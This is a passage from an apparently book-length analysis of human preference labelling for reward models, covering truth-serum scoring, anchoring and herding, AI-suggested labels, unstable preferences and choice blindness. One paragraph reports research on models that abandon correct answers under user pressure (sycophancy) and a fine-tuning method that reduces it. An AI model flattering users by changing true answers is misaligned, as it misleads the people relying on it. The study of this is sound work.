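This score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. A prediction of 20% for blunt scores $0.4\ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.6\ln(0.8/0.6) = -0.10$. The totals are then 0.59 for blunt raters and −0.39 for polite ones.

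The scheme depends on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. A rater who likes the blunt response will usually expect it to be more popular than raters predict on average, so she reports that she prefers it.

That argument fails if raters don't start from the same beliefs about how common each taste is. A rater who likes the blunt response may think her taste is rarer than her colleagues would guess. If she expects 10% of raters to choose blunt and thinks the average prediction will be 20%, she expects a score of $\ln(0.1/0.2) = -0.69$ for blunt and $\ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12$ for polite, so she expects to earn more by hiding her preference. In a real labelling project, nobody can easily verify that raters start from the same beliefs.

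Another objection is that honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone in a large group tosses a coin and predicts an even split, every score is zero, and no rater can gain by being the only one to read the responses. Honest groups earn no more in total, because the scores of all raters always sum to zero when the prediction score has the same weight as the information score. In the example, which uses equal weights, 40% of raters earn 0.59 and 60% lose 0.39. If careful reading takes effort, raters as a group would be better off tossing coins.

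The truth serum also needs many raters per comparison, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons had one label. Each rater has to supply a prediction as well as a choice.

A language model can easily supply many answers to the same question. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treated repeated answers from one model as the group of respondents and trained the model to earn a high truth-serum score. On true-or-false questions, the trained model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23% before training, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This doesn't show that the scheme would work on paid raters, because they would have to believe that an unfamiliar formula rewards honesty, while a model is adjusted by training until it scores well.

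### When pay is not proportional to the score

Proofs that raters do best by answering honestly usually concern the average score, so they assume that a rater values each extra point equally. Companies often prefer to pay a bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold, which breaks that assumption.

Peer truth serum, a simpler relative of the Bayesian scheme, awards points for matching a colleague, with more points for rarer answers, and requires no predictions. Suppose everyone knows that 20% of raters choose blunt, and that those who do have a 30% chance of matching a random colleague. A match on an answer with share $R$ earns $1/R$ points, so a match on blunt earns 5 points and a match on polite earns 1.25. An honest rater averages 1.125 points per question, while someone who always chooses blunt averages 1 point. But the honest rater earns the top score of 5 on only 6% of questions,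 compared with 20% for the rater who always chooses blunt. If the company pays a bonus only for top scores, always choosing blunt is the better strategy.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *stochastically dominant truthfulness*. A scheme meets it if, when everyone else is honest, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then the best strategy for any rater who prefers a higher score, however the company converts scores into pay. They found that none of the existing schemes they examined meets it without strong assumptions about how raters' judgements are related.

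A lottery can fix them. The company turns each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that 0 points gives no chance and 5 points guarantees the prize. In the example, the honest rater wins 22.5% of the time and the one who always chooses blunt wins 20%. With only one prize, nobody can gain by gambling on a top score. The drawback is that a careful rater can easily lose to a careless one by luck. Splitting the work into batches, with a lottery for each, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

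Zhang and colleagues offer a less noisy scheme, *enforced agreement*, for questions with two possible answers. The company fixes how often each answer may appear in a rater's report, say half the time, and randomly flips any excess before counting matches with a colleague. With the same raters as before, someone who reports "polite" on all of 100 questions has 50 answers flipped and matches an honest colleague 50% of the time, while an honest rater has about 30 flipped and matches 52.5% of the time. With more than two possible answers, honesty is still best on average, but the scheme no longer meets the stricter standard.

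Enforced agreement can fail in preference labelling because the proof assumes that a rater knows nothing about a question beyond their own judgement of it, but raters can see which response is polite. If the company labels the responses A and B in random order, someone who always picks the polite one reports A about half the time, so there is hardly any excess to flip. That rater matches an honest colleague 80% of the time, while two honest raters match 72% of the time. To enforce the right balance, the company would have to know which response was polite and that raters were choosing by politeness.

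One reason to avoid threshold bonuses altogether is that raters who know the pass mark can ease off until they only just clear it. *How Humans Help LLMs* models the company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly. Under an all-or-nothing bonus, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels the company checks. If pay rises linearly with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Raising $n$ from 100 to 400 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with linear pay.

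### When the developer wants its own standard

Calibration is easy to defend when a developer wants raters to apply a guideline. An exam board trains its markers to follow one marking scheme so that they don't just reward the essays they personally enjoy. Similarly, a company may decide that its assistant should be polite, or should refuse certain requests. A rater who likes blunt answers can still judge correctly that the guideline favours a polite answer. Without training, the labels would mix the company's rule with each rater's guess at what the company wanted.

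Raters who have been calibrated to a guideline still need to judge separately, but even ten separate judgements are evidence about the guideline, not about how many people like polite answers. If 95% of calibrated labels favour the polite response, a company can say that its rule clearly favours politeness, but not that 95% of people do.

Readers can't check which of these claims a dataset supports unless they know what the raters were told. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found in their survey that guidelines good enough to repeat the work were available for 34.1% of annotation tasks.

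The defence is weaker for matters the guideline doesn't cover. Researchers who correct trainees by example also pass on unwritten habits, such as a liking for bullet points, and those who hire raters based on agreement select for the same habits. A company could measure this effect by asking raters, for a sample of comparisons, which response better follows the guideline and which one they would rather have received. The second answer should not affect raters' pay or chance of further work, because that would give them a reason to make it match the first.

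## Anchoring on order, earlier items and machine suggestions

Raters who work alone and earn no bonus for agreeing can still be anchored, or pulled towards whatever they saw first, as Dora is when she reads A before B. Herding requires an earlier choice by another person, but an anchor can also be a random number, the rater's own previous answer or the response on the left of the screen. A checklist for designers of crowdsourced tasks, published in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), covers herding and anchoring in separate questions. One is whether the task gives workers some notion of other people's evaluations, and the other is whether workers might fix on a particular reference point.

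Displaying an average rating can cause both imitation and anchoring. If a rater sees that a response averages 4.2 out of 5, she may raise her own score because other people liked the response, which is imitation, or because 4.2 is the number in her mind when she chooses a score, which is anchoring. A developer could separate the two by telling some raters that a computer had drawn the number at random. The number's effect on those raters would be anchoring, and any additional effect on raters who were shown it as a genuine average would be imitation.

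A response that appears first by chance can act only as an anchor, because its position doesn't reflect anyone's choice. If a website ranks responses by votes, the position also reflects earlier visitors' choices. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, found a strong bias towards answers near the top of a list. The bias grew when an answer seemed popular and when there were more answers. Developers have turned votes from question-and-answer sites into preference data, which can therefore mix anchoring and herding.

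### Guessing before reading

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested anchoring and herding on the same task. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read a search topic and a document, then marked whether the document was relevant. Their labels matched those of expert assessors about 80% of the time.

To create an anchor, Eickhoff first showed workers only the document's age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index", and asked them for a label. They could only guess, and were right 49% of the time. He then showed them the title and text and let them change their answer. Accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 81% in a group that saw everything at once. Workers who read the text first and saw the useless details afterwards did as well as that group.

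The 67% is what one would expect if workers kept their guess on 44% of the documents and judged the rest as accurately as the comparison group. Some workers may have kept their guesses to save effort, since doing so was quicker than reading the document and the pay was three cents a label. This can't be herding, because nobody else's choice was involved.

To test for herding, Eickhoff showed workers an invented tally of how many of ten earlier workers had called the document relevant. The higher the tally, the more often workers called the document relevant, whether or not it was, although tallies of four to six made little difference. When he showed the real tallies instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, apparently because workers followed early mistakes. In the cascade model, seeing earlier choices makes individual raters more accurate, so these workers were not weighing the votes as that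 model assumes.

A larger experiment covered 4,500 pairs of topics and documents. Overall accuracy was 79% on the ordinary screen, 69% when workers saw earlier votes and 63% when they had to guess first. Eickhoff also trained ranking programs on the labels. On newspaper articles, one program scored 0.32 with ordinary labels, 0.28 with labels from workers who saw earlier votes and 0.21 with labels from workers who guessed first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A standard formula that needs no training scored 0.25. Eickhoff designed the altered screens to produce biases, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to ordinary labelling, but the results show that biased labels can worsen a model trained on them.

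### Order within a pair

*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft study, measured how order affected people's choices when they compared two pages of search results side by side. In one test, 1,000 untrained people saw two pages that differed only in their background, which was white on one and a neon green that made the text hard to read on the other. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, and when it was on the right, 21% did.

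The Bradley-Terry model can accommodate this with one more term, a bonus $b$ for being on the left:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B \pm b)$$

The sign is plus when A is on the left and minus when it is on the right. The two percentages give a score gap of 1.04 against the green page and a bonus of 0.29 for being on the left. That bonus is more than a quarter of the page's penalty for being nearly unreadable.

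The percentages would have been the same if 11% of people had clicked on the left without looking and the rest had been unaffected by position, so this may not be anchoring.

People with experience of the task showed a much smaller bias. Thomas and colleagues collected over 50,000 labels on about 5,000 pairs, showing each pair five times in each order. A page gained about 2% from being on the left. This seems to be a relative increase, because their test statistic fits a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%, or a bonus of 0.02. A bonus this small matters only when two options are nearly equal. People can take in a page of search results at a glance, but they have to read two long AI responses one after the other, so the bias could be larger or smaller for AI responses.

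Random ordering stops a reward model from learning the bias. Over many pairs, every kind of response gets the bonus for coming first equally often, so nothing in the text predicts it. But each label still contains that bonus, and when a pair has only one label, nothing cancels it. Random ordering also leaves the score gaps too small, because raters who always pick the first response then have the same effect as raters who choose at random. If they make up a fifth of all raters and 90% of the others prefer response A, A's score lead falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

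Random ordering also does not guarantee that any one pair is shown equally often in both orders. With ten labels on a pair, it splits them evenly between the two orders only about a quarter of the time. Thomas and colleagues recommend balancing the orders deliberately. A developer who records the order can also estimate the bonus a response gets from its position and subtract it.

A third option can affect how people compare A and B, whatever order A and B appear in. Eickhoff asked workers to rank three documents, in random positions, by relevance to a topic. One document, A, was relevant and another, B, was not. When the third document was unrelated to either, 12% of workers ranked B first, compared with 35% when it was similar to B but worse. Marketers call this the decoy effect. It could also affect projects that split rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT did. The label for A against B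 may then depend on what else was in the batch, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for.

### Items judged earlier in the session

A rater who scores items one at a time may also judge each one against those that came before. Thomas and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 labels, from "bad" to "perfect", that nearly 600 trained judges gave to web pages. The judges were paid by the hour and audited, so they had little reason to rush. If a judge's first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". If it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect".

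Some of this could reflect differences between judges. Their typical scores ranged from 7 to 79 on a 100-point scale, so a judge who starts a session with "perfect" is probably a generous one. But a judge's generosity would last the whole session, whereas the resemblance to the first label was strongest in the second label and faded to chance some time after the tenth. Since the pages came in random order, this fading is better evidence of anchoring than the resemblance alone.

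Earlier items can also push judgements the other way. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and others in which judges first saw twenty documents of controlled quality. Those who had seen good documents were harsher on the next 28 than those who had seen poor ones, by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. One theory that could account for both results holds that people start from the previous item and adjust for the differences they notice. If the differences are hard to see, the new score stays close to the old one, but if they are obvious, people may adjust too much. A developer therefore can't correct for earlier items by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

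Pairwise comparisons offer some protection against anchoring on earlier items. If a run of poor responses makes a rater half a point more lenient, both responses in the next pair gain half a point and the difference between them doesn't change. Scores given to responses separately lack this protection, as do labels that record whether a response meets a quality threshold.

Anchors can also make raters agree more. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowdworkers rate the output of conversational systems. They suggest that anchoring may explain why ratings were more consistent in two of their conditions. People who start from the same reference point tend to give similar ratings, even if that point is a poor one. If so, showing raters the same example at the start of every session could raise agreement without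 improving their judgement.

### Suggestions from a language model

When a language model suggests a label, every rater starts from the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of such suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations and chose the themes that applied, rather than comparing AI responses. The task was subjective, and people working without suggestions often disagreed.

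The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and community resources, with 20 possible tags. Five people annotated each excerpt in each of four conditions. The control group saw no suggestions. The other three groups saw tags proposed by GPT-4, shown as a list headed "Suggested tags", as a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as buttons that were already highlighted. The team repeated the "Suggested tags" condition with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

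The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's suggestions and 91 for those who saw Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. They reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident than the unaided group did, but failed about as many of the questions that tested basic understanding.

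Annotators who saw GPT-4's proposed tags chose labels much closer to the model's. Only 40% of the proposed tags had been applied by a majority of unaided annotators, compared with 81% to 87%, depending on the format, among annotators who saw the proposals. Disclosing that the tags came from an AI therefore can't have made much difference. All five annotators applied a proposed tag 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted on screen.

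The models scored higher when they were tested against labels from people who had seen their suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The largest rise for a single tag was from 0.20 to 0.76, for health education. Llama's average rose from 0.44 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from people it had assisted.

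Anchoring may not explain all of this. Twenty tags are hard to keep in mind, and a suggestion may remind people of one they would have chosen anyway. Majorities of unaided annotators applied the tag for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 excerpts, while majorities of those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. Either the unaided annotators overlooked 15 good examples, or the others accepted doubtful ones. Including some deliberately wrong suggestions would have helped to show which. Annotators comparing two responses have less to overlook, so a similar shift there would be harder to explain as the effect of a reminder.

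### When the suggesting model learned from raters

A model trained on human labels reflects what earlier raters preferred, so a rater who follows its suggestions is indirectly imitating them. Suppose a reward model has learned that 60% of raters prefer A on some kind of pair, and the labelling screen shows "A is better" on every such pair. If half the raters accept the suggestion and the rest judge for themselves, A gets 80% of the new labels instead of 60%. Errors from copying a single earlier rater tend to cancel across similar pairs, but errors from following the model don't, because it makes the same suggestion every time.

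The next model, trained on the new labels, will give the same verdict with more confidence, and will keep giving it if tastes change. Suppose only 20% of raters later prefer A. If half of all raters still accept the model's verdict, A gets 60% of the labels, and collecting more labels in the same way would never reveal the change. The developer could detect the change by hiding the verdict from a random share of raters.

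*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a current system that combines human and machine judgements. Skywork AI gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. In the first stage, human raters checked some of the pairs, each with notes a language model had written on the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to choose between the two responses. Raters could edit the notes and use search engines and AI assistants. For programming questions, they had to have a language model run the code. Raters were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model, and the company counts the result as human annotation.

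The notes could influence the choice without naming a winner. A note that a user would want a thorough answer, for example, would give a rater a reason to pick the longer one. The notes could therefore make raters agree, as the lists of key features in RMB may have done.

There is a good case for the practice all the same. Skywork had the same raters label three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and trained a reward model on each:

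| What raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| machine-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| full procedure, with outside tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Models trained on the three sets before this relabelling had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point advantage of the notes may be mostly chance. The further 2.1 points from the full procedure are less likely to be chance, although search engines may have contributed as much as AI assistants. In a related test, human checking improved the score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone improved it by 0.1.

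This kind of help is easiest to justify when answers can be checked. A rater who can't program will judge code better after seeing whether it runs. On matters of taste, a higher benchmark score is weaker evidence that the help improves ratings, because the benchmark's labels may be biased in the same direction as the notes.

The second stage of Skywork's procedure used no human raters, and a reward model helped choose the training data for its successor. The procedure could keep a pair without further checks if the best reward model so far gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance of being chosen. If the reward model disagreed with the recorded label, language models relabelled the pair after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. A mistake shared by the original label and the reward model could therefore pass into the next round of training. As precautions, Liu, Zeng and colleagues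 searched for pairs like those the reward model had got wrong, and also filtered the data with a second reward model trained only on labels that people had verified.

### Several AI advisers at once

A labelling screen could also show the opinions of several models. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site responded to such panels. Participants made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

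The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the majority of the panel switched to its answer.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| three advisers, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| five advisers, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimity had a large effect, but the number of advisers did not. Across all predictions, participants with five advisers did not switch significantly more often than those with one. A single dissenter among five clearly weakened the panel's influence in two of the three tasks, much as dissenters did in Asch's experiments. Giving the advisers human names, faces and a conversational tone did not reliably change how often people followed them.

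Switching was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than single advisers. But people also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. In the income task with three advisers, participants whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when the whole panel disagreed and 60% when it was split. The advisers were less independent than they looked, since Tsuchiya and Baba had drawn them all from one model trained on 500 cases. Language models trained on similar text could agree for a similar reason. The participants' predictions had right answers, though, and people may be less willing to defer on questions of taste.

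The experiment also suggests a way to use advice without losing the rater's own judgement. A developer can record the rater's choice before showing a suggestion, then record whether the rater changes it. But raters may stick to their first answer, as Eickhoff's workers stuck to their guesses, and ignore a suggestion that would have corrected a mistake.

That safeguard fails if raters consult a chatbot on their own before they choose. Tsuchiya and Baba forbade participants from using generative AI, but a developer who receives only finished labels can't easily tell whether raters followed such a rule. Paying raters to agree makes the problem worse, because people who ask the same chatbot tend to give the same answers.

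If 30% of raters adopt the same chatbot's verdict, and that verdict varies across similar pairs the way another rater's choice would, labels on the same pair have a correlation of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, even though no rater has seen another's answer. By the formula for the effective number of labels, no matter how many labels are collected on that pair, they are equivalent to at most about 11 independent ones.

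## Answers given without a settled preference

A rater can prefer one answer and pick the other. Other raters may have no preference, or may form one only when they see the question. The page offers two buttons, so they still click one, and the reward model is trained on that click in the same way as any other.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the first answer poorly predicted the second, and many people seemed to be answering at random. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to reward models in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They explain that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to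 avoid looking ignorant, and that answers change a great deal when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever is salient at that moment. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the idea in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Part of the evidence is that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale. They also choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate".

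A constructed preference still contains some information because, unlike a non-attitude, it reflects a leaning. Suppose a rater judging a chatbot's neutral reply to a political question approves when she happens to think of balance and disapproves when she happens to think of evasiveness. If she approves three times out of four, she has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable.

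Raters without a settled preference seem open to cues, including other people's choices. If they choose at random, they only shrink the score gap between the options, as careless votes on Arena do. If they follow a choice they are shown, they can exaggerate or reverse the gap.

The idea that people without a settled preference follow others more readily is an inference here, because the human experiments in this section didn't show participants anyone else's choices. A rater with no preference might copy a visible vote, but might also pick the answer on the left, the longer answer or one at random.

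### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at every later turn.

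The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They rated users' requests, so this isn't preference data about AI responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

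The threshold makes a fairly high rate likely. The team chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the differences in each person's scores. In a normal distribution centred on zero, 32% of differences exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however consistent the raters are.

Many of the pairs also differed in ways that could justify different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, a participant may have liked one response more. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs differed in harmfulness. One of these pairs, for example, consists of a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details it holds on its pupils. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases were score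 differences of more than 15 points in the direction they expected.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool, since an appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues' totals imply that participants rated about 42,000 pairs of answers from different models to the same opening prompt. If those make up most of the larger pool, the 56% largely measures how often people preferred one model's answer to another's.

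### Forty-four repeated ratings

The best candidates for unstable preferences are the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 of these with scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by likely cause:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-attitude | 25 (57%) | a greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
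| constructed preference | 14 (32%) | a noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | a reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among raters. The team selected the 44 because the scores conflicted, so people who gave a repeated item the same score twice are missing. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this.

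Ghafouri and colleagues also considered the content of each exchange when sorting the cases, including whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the 18 cases that involved opinions, values or a writing task. A pattern like this was bound to appear once content had guided the sorting, though they take it as evidence that their categories capture something real. The result also fits poorly with their argument that non-attitudes matter most for judgements about values, because every non-attitude they found in PRISM involved small talk or facts.

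A simpler explanation for some of the 44 may be that the participant rated one of two identical answers and ignored the other. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 as ratings from different occasions, but from the second turn onwards, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model side by side. A model that replies twice to "thank you" can easily write the same thing both times. Kirk and colleagues report that scores cluster at exactly 50, where the slider stayed if nobody moved it. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of 50. In one of them, a participant thanks the model for its advice, and the model's identical replies score 100 and 50.

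This can't fully explain the greeting's three scores. No screen showed more than two answers from the same model, so the scores must come from at least two screens. The 50 could come from an untouched slider, but the 10 and the 100 would still conflict.

### Different words for the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

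A gap of 100 points on two such requests is hard to defend. Smaller gaps might reflect a reasonable reading of the words. The average score was 79.6 for the first version and 64.7 for the second, which suggests that raters as a group found the first more alarming. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Large gaps appeared in 24% of cases for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about reverse-engineering software, but only 5% for a plainly harmless pair about where Goldman Sachs executives studied.

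With only three equivalent pairs, a different choice of prompts could change the overall rate considerably. The team also surveyed 15 people and found that two of them (about 13%) changed their scores by 15 points or more between equivalent wordings.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of prompts scored by the same rater.

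Raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters with high ratios, and the correlation between the ratio and a rater's average score was −0.65. The team concludes that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

But a perfectly consistent rater can have a high ratio. Suppose there are ten prompts about self-harm, from mild to severe, and ten harmless ones. A strict rater gives 100 to all ten self-harm prompts and 0 to the rest. Her scores don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is 0. A lenient rater gives 100 to the five most severe prompts and 0 to everything else. His scores have a variance of 2,500 within the theme and 1,875 overall, so his ratio is 1.33. Each would give the same scores again if asked. The lenient rater looks inconsistent because he distinguishes between mild and severe requests, a distinction Li and colleagues built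 the dataset to elicit.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. In the appendix, the team repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the cutoff. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the team drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts, 17 changes are 11.3% of the total. Adding the other 11 gives 18.7%, but those changes came from using only the less consistent raters.

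Almost any filter that left stricter raters in place would change some verdicts. Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a small shift in the average can cross the cutoff. Recomputing the verdicts from a random half of the raters would show how many change by chance.

### Noise, inattention and a cheap test

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough to solve the problem, because different types of response need different treatment. For instance, they say a developer should discard a non-attitude but redesign the question behind a constructed preference. This argument is sound if developers can tell the types apart, but the team concedes that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look identical in the data.

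Inattention is a stronger alternative explanation. The team replies that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. But raters may well pay less attention when the subject is a greeting than when it is a reactor, so variation with content doesn't rule out inattention. The distinction matters to developers because better pay or shorter sessions might fix inattention but wouldn't give raters a settled preference.

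Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how common these responses are in other preference data, or whether filtering them out would improve a reward model. To start finding out, they propose repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. On a $5,000 labelling job, repeating 5% would cost $250.

They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who tosses a coin on every comparison. With 20 repeats, such a rater has only a 2% chance of matching their earlier choices on 15 or more, compared with 99% for a rater who repeats 90% of choices. The test is less decisive for raters in between. Someone who repeats 70% of choices has about a 42% chance of reaching 15 matches. Like the self-check in *How Humans Help LLMs*, repeats also don't detect raters who are consistent in an unintended way, such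 as one who reads "helpful" as "comforting" while everyone else reads it as "informative".

### Defending a choice one did not make

One might expect raters with clear reasons for a choice to notice if they were told they had made the opposite one. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's public preference data and picked the better response in each pair. On some trials, a new page then showed only the chosen response and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

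Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 trials (9%). Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the first such experiment, published by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people who had chosen between photographs of faces noticed 13% of swaps.

One of Wu's participants compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

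Not all the undetected swaps fooled people so completely. Wu had language models trace what each written reason referred to, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Trials |
|---|---|
| pointed out the swap | 18 (9%) |
| gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| gave reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 (21%) |
| gave reasons too vague to trace | 71 (35.5%) |

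In the 69 trials in the second row, participants described the response they had picked while looking at the other one. They may have been writing from memory without checking the page, or they may have noticed the error and ignored it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, but nine people who never mentioned a swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is therefore better read as the share of swaps that participants did not mention, some of which may not have deceived them.

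The experiment does give grounds for distrusting the reasons people offer. At least a fifth of the time, participants sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made. Wu also cites an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. A rater who has followed a colleague's vote or the order on the screent might likewise explain the choice by the quality of the answer. The same caution applies to the written reasons that Chua and colleagues collected in Malaysia. Reasons still have some value, because when participants missed the switch and Wu could trace their reason to one of the two responses, it fitted the real choice more often than the false one, by 69 to 42.

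The experiment doesn't show that the labels in preference data are wrong. The swap happened after the participant clicked, and an ordinary labelling system would have stored the choice by then. Someone can choose carefully and still fail to notice a substitution a moment later. Also, most labelling work doesn't ask for written reasons, and raters can often still see both responses.

Wu mentions that participants agreed with the original labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time. This isn't evidence that any rater was inconsistent, because two raters can disagree while each holds a stable preference. Asking the same people to make the same choices a week later would have tested their consistency directly.

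### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu next measured how much damage many unstable labels could do. He reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons and trained reward models on the result. He used two networks, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

DeBERTa's average score gap in favour of the preferred response halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved at about 33%. Accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information and accuracy fell to chance.

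Much of this follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If a share $s$ of labels is reversed at random, a response that should win with probability $P$ wins with probability

$$P' = (1-s)P + s(1-P)$$

If 16% of labels are reversed ($s = 0.16$), a response that should win 90% of comparisons wins only 77%, and its score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.22. It remains the favourite as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, so a model with enough data can still rank most pairs correctly while underestimating every gap.

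Smaller reward gaps can be corrected in reinforcement learning, because behaviour depends on the gap divided by the penalty strength $\beta$. If every gap halves, halving $\beta$ restores the original behaviour. The damage comes from changes in which response ranks higher. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, and with 30% reversed, it ranked 20% differently. Some of these differences would appear anyway between models trained from different random starts.

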